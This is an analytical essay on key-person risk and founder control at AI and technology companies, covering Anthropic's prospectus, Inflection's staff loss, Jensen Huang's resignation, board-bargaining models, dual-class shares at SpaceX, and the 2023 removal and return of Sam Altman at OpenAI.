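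Studies of executive deaths cannot measure the harm to a company when departing leaders start a competitor. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, OpenAI lost their work and gained a competitor that went public before it did. Other leaders have since left OpenAI to start smaller competitors. Ilya Sutskever left in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab.

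Estimates based on executives' deaths can also overstate the harm of a dismissal. A board dismisses a chief executive because it has some reason to think another person would do better, so the average dismissed executive should be easier to improve on than the average one who dies. The board can prepare for a dismissal by choosing a successor and talking to important employees first. Whether a dismissal does more or less harm than a death therefore depends mainly on how many people would leave with the leader and whether the board has prepared.

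### Anthropic's dependence on its founders and researchers

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it is "highly dependent" on its co-founders, senior managers and most important technical staff, and that the business could suffer if rapid growth weakened the company's culture, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Dependence on key people is a standard warning for a technology company, but the warning about culture is more informative at a company that recruits people partly through its mission, because employees may leave if they stop believing in that mission.

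Anthropic has already lost some outside supporters. Nolan describes a bitter split between the company and the AI safety movement that helped create it. If researchers in that movement tell their friends not to work at Anthropic, the company could find it harder to replace the people it loses.

Human Resources Director reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee exceeded $6.6 million in the year to September 2026, up from $1.4 million a year earlier. Anthropic attributes the increase partly to its employees' use of Claude, so the figure may overstate how much more important each employee has become. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its models "increasingly perform our research". A model that can do a researcher's work makes that researcher easier to replace, but it does less to replace a person whom investors trust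 or whom colleagues would follow. AI may therefore be shifting the risk from technical experts to leaders. The share of junior staff in Anthropic's technical departments also fell from 21% to 14% between early 2025 and October 2026, which leaves the company fewer people to train as future experts.

Nolan counts Dario Amodei's reputation among the five risks that stood out most in the filing. A company that ties its public image to one person can be harmed by what that person says or does while still in the job. The person's departure would remove that source of risk but create another.

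Key-person risk at the top of Anthropic is concentrated in one family. If Dario and Daniela Amodei left together, the company would lose its chief executive, president and board chair.

The list of founders with votes is also a poor guide to who matters to the business. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company left Mann out of the voting group, though it told the publication that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". If Mann left, the Founder LLC's votes would not change, but Anthropic could still lose skill and staff.

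### How Inflection lost its founders and most of its staff

Inflection AI shows how quickly a company can lose its team. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with researcher Karén Simonyan and investor Reid Hoffman. It was a public benefit corporation and made a chatbot called Pi. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of about $4 billion.

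On 19 March 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining to lead a new consumer AI division. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft did not buy Inflection but, according to press reports, paid it about $650 million, most of it for a licence to use Inflection's models and the rest for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection used the money to repay its investors, who reportedly received slightly more than they had put in. The company appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and switched from its consumer chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

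Britain's competition regulator later decided that hiring the team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger, though it cleared the deal. It treated the team and its knowledge as a business that had changed hands.

Inflection's legal form did not prevent this, because the duties of a public benefit corporation fall on its directors, not on employees who resign. Microsoft's payment compensated the investors, but the people Inflection was meant to benefit had no claim on the money. Hoffman, one of Inflection's founders, also sat on Microsoft's board at the time, so he had duties to the company that was hiring Inflection's staff.

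Similar deals followed, including Google's agreement in August 2024 to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and rehire its founders. A rival could not easily do this to the whole of Anthropic, because compensating investors in a company worth over $1 trillion would be too expensive. It could still hire one important research group without owing Anthropic's shareholders anything.

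### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, a much larger company, and left its board. He had founded the chipmaker and led it for 33 years. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive and that the research firm Bernstein halved its share price target.

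AiSeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that Nvidia's shares fell about 8% in after-hours trading on 11 November and were down more than 14% at their lowest after the announcement on 12 November. They partly recovered to close that day at $166.19, down 4.34%. With about 24 billion Nvidia shares, that implied a loss of roughly $180 billion in market value.

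The measured effect of a CEO transition depends heavily on which days one counts. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026) covers the five trading days to 13 November. The main American indexes rose over that period, so the abnormal return was probably below −12.75%. But if the shares fell 4.34% on the day of the announcement, they must have fallen nearly 9% over the other four days, three of which came before the announcement.

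Some of that earlier fall may have been a reaction to the same news. Barmann's *Jensen Huang Resigns, Nvidia Shares Tumble* (2026) notes that reports of the board considering Huang's removal had appeared less than a day before he resigned. Investors who read them would have started selling before the official announcement, so the fall on 12 November alone understates the effect. A longer window includes the leak but also more unrelated news. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang's Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) points out that Nvidia's shares had already fallen from their October record, investors were worried about AI companies' valuations generally, and quarterly results were due.

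The reason for Huang's departure is a more serious problem for interpreting the price. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) refers to reports of an affair with an alleged spy. PBS News reports that Huang disputes that the person was a Chinese asset. Whatever the truth, investors had to consider possible investigations and tighter government control of Nvidia's exports as well as the loss of its leader. Nvidia's official notice gave no reason for the resignation, so they also had to guess whether worse news was coming.

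Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk. The market's reaction to his return is therefore not a clean check on its reaction to his resignation, because the same announcement also eased the fear of government action. Investors who had expected him to return would also have sold less when he resigned.

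The episode supports only the rough conclusion that investors thought Huang's sudden loss was costly but far from fatal to Nvidia. Bernstein's forecast was much more pessimistic than the closing share price. Nvidia had products to sell, a long-serving finance chief to take over, and no sign of staff leaving with Huang for a competitor. An AI company whose researchers followed its leader to a rival would be in a much weaker position.

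### Insurance, vesting and shared leadership

Key-person insurance can pay for a successor search and reassure lenders at a small firm, but it is almost irrelevant at a company worth $1 trillion. A $201 million life policy sold to a technology billionaire in 2014, a world record at the time, would cover about 0.1% of a $200 billion loss.

Vesting gives people a financial reason to stay. An employee typically earns a grant of shares gradually over about four years and loses the unearned part by leaving. This works best while most of a person's wealth is in shares they have not yet earned. Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, that many employees were about to become millionaires or even billionaires. People with that much money can afford to leave, and a rival can replace the shares they would lose. California,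 where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also does not enforce most contracts that would stop employees from joining a competitor.

A mission-driven company has a further reason to be careful with financial ties. Employees who think it has abandoned its purpose can put pressure on its leaders by resigning and explaining why, but they are less likely to do so if they could lose a fortune. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI withdrew the terms. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away most of their shares, which weakens their financial ties to the company but does not affect any loyalty they feel to the mission or to one another.

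Shared leadership reduces the damage from a single death or resignation. Anthropic has seven founders who share the deciding vote, whereas Nvidia had one founder at the top. But sharing votes and titles does not necessarily spread the most important work. The Danish hospital study suggests this because the absence of other senior executives had no effect comparable to the chief executive's. Shared leadership helps most if several people can run the company, know its main investors and have the trust of its staff, and least if they would all leave over the same disagreement.

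### Succession plans

A good succession plan names someone who could take over immediately and develops several candidates for a planned change. Apple is the best-known success. Tim Cook ran the company during Steve Jobs's medical leaves, so investors had already seen him do the job when Jobs resigned in August 2011. Apple's shares closed less than 1% lower the next day. However, Jobs had been on leave since January, so the share price probably already reflected much of the bad news.

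Succession plans are hardest to make at the companies that need them most. A chief executive can become harder to replace by not training an obvious successor and by keeping important relationships to themselves. Directors who want a plan may therefore need to insist on meeting senior staff and major investors without the chief executive. Venture investors once treated replacing a founder as a normal stage in a company's growth, but a founder with special voting rights can now refuse to be replaced.

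The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt and publish guidelines that cover succession, including in an emergency. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, has no equivalent rule.

Anthropic has said more about who will control its votes after the founders than about who would run the business. According to KSL, Anthropic expects to outlive the group that created it, and its filing provides for the end of the founders' special share. If Dario Amodei left, the board would choose his replacement, but no successor is publicly known.

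OpenAI has none either. In 2025 it hired Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, to run its products as chief executive of applications under Altman. She took on part of the work of leading the company, but OpenAI did not present her as his successor. Later that year, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. Even if a model could one day make the decisions, that remark does not settle who would take charge if Altman left suddenly.

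Naming a replacement for a chief executive is easier than securing employees' support. When OpenAI's board announced Altman's dismissal in 2023, it had an interim chief executive ready but had not secured the support of the employees she would have to lead.

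## How founders gain power over the boards that oversee them

A founder's power over a board can come from legal rights, such as special votes and a board seat, or from what the founder knows and who would leave with them. A company can remove the legal rights by amending its charter, but not the founder's knowledge or the staff's loyalty. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff were loyal to him.

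### Where a founder's power comes from

Many founders keep control through shares that carry ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *s* of the company, all of it in shares with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has a majority when *k* × *s* is greater than 1 − *s*, so *s* must be more than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, owning just over 9.1% of the company is enough. Anthropic's Class F share gives its founders a majority of the general vote however little they own. The founders asked for this late in the company's growth; The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that they had never had extra votes before.

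A board seat gives a founder one vote, but the founder's presence at meetings may matter more. Directors are less likely to share their doubts about a chief executive who is listening, so both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require directors to meet regularly without executives. A founder who also chairs the board can influence what it discusses and when.

Founders often help to choose directors too, and they tend to know the candidates. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, appointed the venture capitalist Roelof Botha as an independent director and audit committee member less than a week after listing its shares in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Picks Sequoia's Roelof Botha to Board Days After IPO* (2026) notes that Botha was finance chief of PayPal more than two decades ago, when Musk ran it, and that his firm has invested in SpaceX. The PayPal connection is too old to count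 under the exchanges' automatic tests. This suggests how a founder's old colleagues can qualify as independent, though the connection does not prove that Botha is biased.

Researchers call directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. If the founder has always been chief executive, every director who joined later counts as co-opted, whether the founder chose them or an outside body did, such as Anthropic's Trust.

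Part-time directors also depend on managers for most of what they know. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model by Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues in which only the chief executive can see how good a project is before starting it. If the board dismisses anyone who starts nothing, weak chief executives will start bad projects to keep their jobs, but if it promises to keep everyone, it cannot remove the weak ones. A sensible board may therefore let a chief executive pursue a doubtful strategy, because the result will show how able they are. This is reasonable when the strategy is to open shops, but dangerous when it is to release an AI model that might cause serious harm.

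### How success weakens oversight

Being hard to replace gives a founder power without any special legal right. The standard account of how this works is a model by Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*. It has five steps:

1. The company performs well or badly for a period, and the board revises its opinion of the chief executive's ability.
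2. The board either hires a replacement or bargains with the chief executive over pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board.
3. The new board decides whether to investigate the chief executive's ability further, which costs it time and effort. A less independent board is less inclined to do so.
4. If the board investigates, it uses what it learns to keep or replace the chief executive.
5. The company earns its final profits, which are higher on average if the person in charge is more able.

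Chief executives in the model value the job beyond its pay. Further investigation by the board can only increase their risk of losing it, so they want a board that will investigate less. How much they can demand depends on how much better they seem than their likely successors. A chief executive with an outstanding record can obtain a friendlier board, while one with a poor record is likely to lose the job.

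The directors willingly give up some independence because they start with the level they think best, and a small move away from it does almost no harm. A pay rise, by contrast, costs the full amount from the first dollar.

Suppose that reducing the board's independence by *x* points costs the company 0.1 × *x*² million dollars, and that the chief executive values each point at $1 million. The first point costs the company $100,000. Five points cost it $2.5 million and are worth $5 million to the chief executive, so the company saves $2.5 million if the board offers them instead of a $5 million pay rise. Each further point costs the company more than it is worth to the chief executive, so the bargaining stops at five.

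In this model, oversight weakens without corruption or carelessness, because the directors have good evidence that the chief executive is able. It stays weak even if the business later changes in ways that call for different abilities. Developing strong internal candidates prepares a board for an emergency, and it also reduces what the chief executive can demand, because a credible successor makes the chief executive less exceptional.

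Adams and colleagues review several tests of the model. Boone and colleagues (2007) found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had served longer or owned more shares. Ryan and Wiggins (2004) found that as chief executives gained more control over their boards, their pay depended less on the share price. Baker and Gompers (2003) also found that boards were less independent where the chief executive had more bargaining power by other measures. However, they found slightly more outside directors where the chief executive had served longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

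These studies report correlations, and companies choose boards to suit their circumstances, so the studies cannot show that bargaining caused the difference. *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?* (Celentano, 2020) estimates a related model and finds that most of the gains from bargaining go into the chief executive's pay. This fits poorly with the 1998 model's prediction that boards give up independence more readily than money.

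Anthropic's founders gained their extra votes as the company prepared for its listing, when their bargaining power should be greatest under Hermalin and Weisbach's model. But the Trust still elects most of the directors, so the founders did not obtain a friendlier majority on the board. An outside body that chooses directors can block the bargain described in the model, unless it too comes to see the chief executive as irreplaceable.

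### When a board gains by dismissing a chief executive

A board that is free to dismiss a chief executive still has to decide whether it is worthwhile. It gains by doing so only if

*G* > *X* + *C*

where *G* is the improvement it expects from the successor, *X* is the value that would leave with the old chief executive, and *C* is the directors' own costs. Those costs include lost friendships, months of extra work, public criticism and perhaps their seats. Shareholders do not bear them, so a board acting only for shareholders would dismiss whenever *G* is greater than *X*.

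In a hypothetical company worth $100 billion, the board thinks a better chief executive would add $8 billion to the company's value. Dismissing the current one would lose contacts and knowledge worth $3 billion, and the directors dislike the prospect of a fight as much as they would dislike a $2 billion loss to the company. They dismiss the chief executive because the $8 billion gain outweighs the combined $5 billion.

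Now suppose the staff are loyal to the chief executive. The board thinks there is a 20% chance that they would leave together, which would lose the company a further $40 billion. This adds an expected loss of 0.20 × $40 billion, or $8 billion, and raises *X* to $11 billion.

| In billions of dollars | Staff certain to stay | 20% chance that staff leave |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement from the successor (*G*) | 8 | 8 |
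| Value that leaves (*X*) | 3 | 11 |
| Directors' own costs (*C*) | 2 | 2 |
| Board's net gain from dismissal | 3 | −5 |

The directors now keep the chief executive, although they have the same votes as before and nobody has resigned. A 7.5% chance of a mass departure would be enough to cancel the board's gain from dismissing the chief executive, because the expected loss would be 0.075 × $40 billion, or $3 billion. For shareholders, who do not bear the directors' costs, the figure is 12.5%. If the chance is between the two figures, the board keeps a chief executive whom the shareholders would be better off without.

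*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) argues that managers can deliberately make themselves costly to replace by investing in projects that are worth more under their own management than under anyone else's. A chief executive's personal ties with investors and staff have the same effect, and they may also be good for the company, so directors will find it hard to object to them.

Nobody can observe *C* directly. Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010) infers it from how seldom boards dismiss chief executives. The average board in his model behaves as if replacing one would cost shareholders at least $200 million, though most of that is not a real cost to shareholders. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) gives the averages from the published version as $1 billion for the directors' private costs and $300 million for direct costs such as severance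 pay. Removing the private costs would raise shareholder value by 3% if nothing else changed, but it might also make it harder to attract a talented chief executive, which is a reason shareholders may accept a friendly board. The estimates also depend on the model correctly separating private costs from real ones, which could be difficult because a board afraid of losing staff might behave much like a board afraid of losing friends.

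For directors who put a mission first, *G* and *X* have to include effects on the mission as well as money. These directors might accept a $40 billion loss to remove someone they thought was about to do great harm. But if the staff took their knowledge to a rival without similar safeguards, the directors would lose any say over how the staff used it. The threat of a mass departure can therefore restrain even directors who don't care about the share price.

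### Should founders keep control?

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016), the best-known defence of founder control, argues that a founder may have a good idea whose value they cannot prove to investors, because it depends on knowledge or judgment that investors lack. If investors can replace the founder, they may do so during a bad year, just before the idea pays off. Control lets the founder carry on, and if the idea works, investors share the gains in proportion to what they own. The paper's example is Henry Ford, who fell out with the investors in an earlier car company before succeeding with the Ford Motor Company.

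Adams and colleagues describe a related argument by Almazan and Suarez for weak boards. In it, a chief executive can put in demanding extra effort that only the board can see. Once the work is done, a strong board can cut the chief executive's pay by threatening to hire someone else. A chief executive who expects this will not make the effort. A weak board cannot make that threat against someone who has done good work, so shareholders may do better with a weak board.

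Both arguments assume that the founder gains when the shareholders do, or at least wants the company to succeed. A mission-driven company has a further reason to protect its founders, because investors might remove them for spending too much on safety. But the founder Goshen and Hamdani describe can eventually be judged by whether the business makes money. If a founder's vision is that AI will benefit humanity under their leadership, outsiders may never be able to agree on whether it has succeeded.

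*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2017) objects mainly to control that has no end date. A founder who was the best leader when the company went public may not be the best twenty years later, when the market has changed or the founder is old. Bebchuk and Kastiel's main example is the media owner Sumner Redstone, who still controlled Viacom and CBS in his nineties while others disputed his mental capacity in court. They propose that special voting rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to extend them.

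Founders are unlikely to give up control voluntarily, because other people bear most of the losses from bad leadership. If a company would be worth $1 billion more without a founder who owns 10% of it, stepping aside would raise the value of that founder's shares by $100 million. The founder will stay if being in charge is worth more to them than that gain. After their promised donations, Anthropic's seven founders will together own about 2% of the company, so the same $1 billion increase would be worth only $20 million to them combined. Their promise reduces the temptation to put profit before the mission, but it also reduces how much they would lose by running the company badly.

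Anthropic's Class F share has no fixed expiry date. Bebchuk and Kastiel's remedy, a renewal vote by unaffiliated shareholders, would be awkward there because those shareholders might end founder control just when it was protecting expensive safety work. Giving the vote to the Trust would avoid this problem, but the trustees would then have to judge the founders' performance openly, which they have never had to do.

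Hamdani and Kastiel's *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) describes a kind of power that an expiry date would do little to limit. It defines a superstar as a chief executive whom directors, investors and the market believe to be uniquely valuable to the company. Even fully independent directors will defer to such a person, because they share the belief and fear for the share price. In the Tesla pay case, Chancellor McCormick called Musk the "paradigmatic" superstar chief executive. In the inequality, directors who think this way expect a small or negative *G* and a large *X*. The belief may be correct, and only a run of bad results or a convincing alternative to the chief executive would remove it.

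### What happens to companies that founders control

Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied large listed American companies, about 11% of which still had a founder as chief executive. The founder-led companies spent more on research and equipment and made more acquisitions in their own line of business. An investor who held equal amounts of stock in each of them from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a standard benchmark by 8.3% a year, or by 4.4% a year after allowing for differences in industry, company and chief executive.

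This is good evidence that founders can run large companies well, but not that boards should protect them from dismissal. The founders in the sample had stayed in charge while their companies grew large, and many others had presumably failed or left before then. The period also includes the technology boom of the late 1990s.

*Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) finds that replacing a founder improved the performance of venture-backed start-ups. A simple comparison suggests the opposite, because investors are more likely to replace founders when a company is already in trouble. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' rules on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. When a state makes these agreements easier to enforce, start-ups have fewer outside executives to choose from and so replace fewer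 founders, a drop unrelated to the start-ups' own results.

The same legal changes also make it harder for a start-up to hire engineers and easier to keep them, which weakens the method. The result applies to founders whom investors would replace if a good candidate were available, and these are probably not the most exceptional founders. The two studies are therefore compatible. The founders who last may be unusually good, while many of the rest would do better to step aside. A rule that protects every founder keeps both groups in place.

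Studies of companies with unequal voting rights suggest that the benefits of this structure fade with age. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that investors valued these companies more highly at listing than similar companies with one vote per share, but that the difference disappeared within six to nine years on average. *Sticking Around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found that as companies with unequal voting rights matured, their valuations, profit margins and innovation declined relative to those of companies with one vote per share. Both results are better evidence for putting an expiry date on unequal voting rights than for banning them.

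Founders are nevertheless getting unequal votes more often. Lichtenberg reports figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all newly listed companies, up from an average of about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

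A three-year period is too short to settle the argument, because it ends well before the age at which the other studies found the advantage disappears. Founders of the most promising companies have the most power to demand extra votes, as the Hermalin-Weisbach model would predict. Some of the 19 points may therefore reflect how promising the companies already were rather than the effect of unequal votes.

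### xAI and SpaceX

Musk's AI company, xAI, had a public purpose but no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's Trust. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". According to The Decoder, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report. These requirements were stricter than Delaware's reporting rule for public benefit corporations.

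In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a CNBC report based on state records, notes that Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI at the time. The public did not learn of the change until 2025. If a company's owners can drop its legal purpose whenever they like, that purpose offers no protection against a founder who controls their votes.

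Musk then combined xAI with his other companies. xAI acquired X (formerly Twitter) in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Anyone who wants to own part of xAI now has to buy SpaceX shares and accept SpaceX's terms.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, shortly before the listing, describes Class A shares for the public, with one vote each, and Class B shares for insiders, with ten votes each. SpaceX expected Musk to hold 82.4% of the votes after the offering, while Fortune (2026) put his share of the equity at 42%. The Class B holders elect 51% of the directors by themselves, rounded up to a whole number. Only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive.

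This last provision goes further than ordinary founder control. Experts in a Reuters report, relayed in Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), pointed out that boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss even a founder who has most of the votes. The founder can retaliate by replacing the directors, but that takes time, and in an emergency a few weeks under someone else might matter. SpaceX's directors cannot remove Musk even for that long. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, another version of the Reuters reporting, describes his removal as effectively a vote by Musk himself. The removal inequality is therefore irrelevant at SpaceX, because the directors could not remove Musk even if they concluded that the gains outweighed the losses.

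Musk's control of SpaceX has no end date and could grow. When other insiders sell Class B shares, the shares turn into one-vote stock unless Musk is the buyer, according to Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026). But SpaceX warns investors that if Musk sold enough of his own Class B shares, another holder could gain the power to elect most of the board.

Shareholders who disagree with Musk have few other remedies. To sue on the company's behalf, they must together own at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price. To put most proposals to a vote, they must hold a similar stake for at least six months and ask holders of 67% of the voting power for support. Anthropic's shareholders need a far smaller stake to sue over its mission.

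SpaceX cannot remove Musk, and it says it is "highly dependent" on him. It has no life insurance on him and acknowledges that he divides his time between SpaceX, Tesla and other ventures. Its charter also allows him to own or run competing businesses.

Large investors objected before the listing. *Public Company, Private Control* (Epstein) reports that the officials in charge of New York's public pension funds and CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, asked SpaceX to drop Musk's protection from removal and give every share one vote. Fortune found that the filing of 20 May contained all the provisions they had criticised. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, also complained that the unequal votes had no meaningful expiry. Its letter, published by the Maryland Comptroller (2026), argues that investors' votes should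 be in proportion to their holdings. SpaceX went ahead with the public offering, which was the largest on record. Investors evidently preferred owning SpaceX on Musk's terms to not owning it, which gave him the kind of bargaining power Hermalin and Weisbach had in mind.

In October 2026, after Musk called a merger of SpaceX and Tesla a "good idea", both companies formed special committees of directors. According to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*, SpaceX's committee is evaluating a combination and Tesla's is exploring a closer relationship. Musk runs both companies and can elect and remove most of SpaceX's board, whose members make up its committee, though the committee may still negotiate hard over the price.

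## The removal and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors could dismiss their chief executive by majority vote, which SpaceX's directors cannot do today. No shareholder could vote OpenAI's directors out for it, and they owed their duties to a mission instead of to investors. Even Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no power over the board (Fortune, 2023). The directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November and agreed to take him back on 21 November, although nobody had overruled them or taken away their votes.

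### How four directors came to act

OpenAI's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left that year: Reid Hoffman, the investor who had co-founded Inflection; Will Hurd, a former congressman; and Shivon Zilis, who worked for Elon Musk and has four children with him. The board did not replace them, which left three insiders and three outsiders. The insiders were Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

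With all six directors voting, a dismissal needed four votes. The three independent directors could not remove Altman alone, so they depended on Sutskever, who worked for him. The independent directors held no equity in OpenAI, but Sutskever later testified that he had a stake in the company.

Ilya Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became the case because three directors left. The dismissal therefore depended on who happened to have left as well as on what Altman had done.

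The directors could not count on keeping their majority. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that discussed criticism of OpenAI's safety measures and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed asking her to leave the board with Altman, and at one point supported the idea. If a supporter of Altman had taken her seat, the four votes for removing him would have become three out of six, which may be one reason the directors moved so fast.

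### The evidence against Altman

Toner testified that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single event, according to Fortune (2026). She said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had long talked about removing Altman.

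One of the most concrete accusations concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

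Local News Matters (2026) reports that Altman also told the directors that the model needed no safety review. Accounts differ on whether it went through one anyway. Sutskever, who described the episode in his memo, testified that he did not know. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said that if the accusation was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

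The directors had their own complaints. Toner and McCauley learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Zilis, a director at the time of the launch, testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about it (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley said there had been "repeated crisis events" and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them.

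Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all described Altman under oath as less than honest, but their accounts were not all independent. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She was also the source of his claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, and Sutskever never checked it with that executive. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The ChatGPT complaint and Toner's evidence about what Altman told the board do not depend on Murati.

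Altman denied lying to the directors and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. He testified that "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release. The main dispute over ChatGPT is therefore about why he left them out. Murati, the witness most damaging to him, called her own concerns "completely management related" and, within days of his dismissal, wanted him back.

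### From 17 to 22 November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the four directors told Murati that they were dismissing Altman and making her interim chief executive. She had less than a day to prepare. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman.

The directors told Altman in a video call at noon California time that he was being removed, and they published their statement immediately. In it, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no example. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay as an employee, and they predicted "a seamless transition".

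Brockman resigned that day, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, and several other researchers. According to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 court documents, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

By Saturday morning Altman was on a call with the board. Microsoft spent the day creating a subsidiary that could employ him and had the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. It estimated that taking in OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion, or about $32 million for each of the 770 employees.

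Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He did not know which side had suggested it. Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as more supportive, Toner most of all.

On Sunday the directors announced that they stood by their decision to remove Altman. Murati had by then sided with him, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. That night Nadella announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023) that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. He also promised to keep working with OpenAI under Shear, so Microsoft would have a team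 to work with whether or not Altman returned.

Almost all of OpenAI's staff then signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. The number of signatures grew from about 700, out of 770 employees, to more than 750, or about 97%, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati signed first, and Sutskever, whose vote had made the dismissal possible, signed on Monday. The other three directors still held a majority on the four-person board and could legally have refused to give way.

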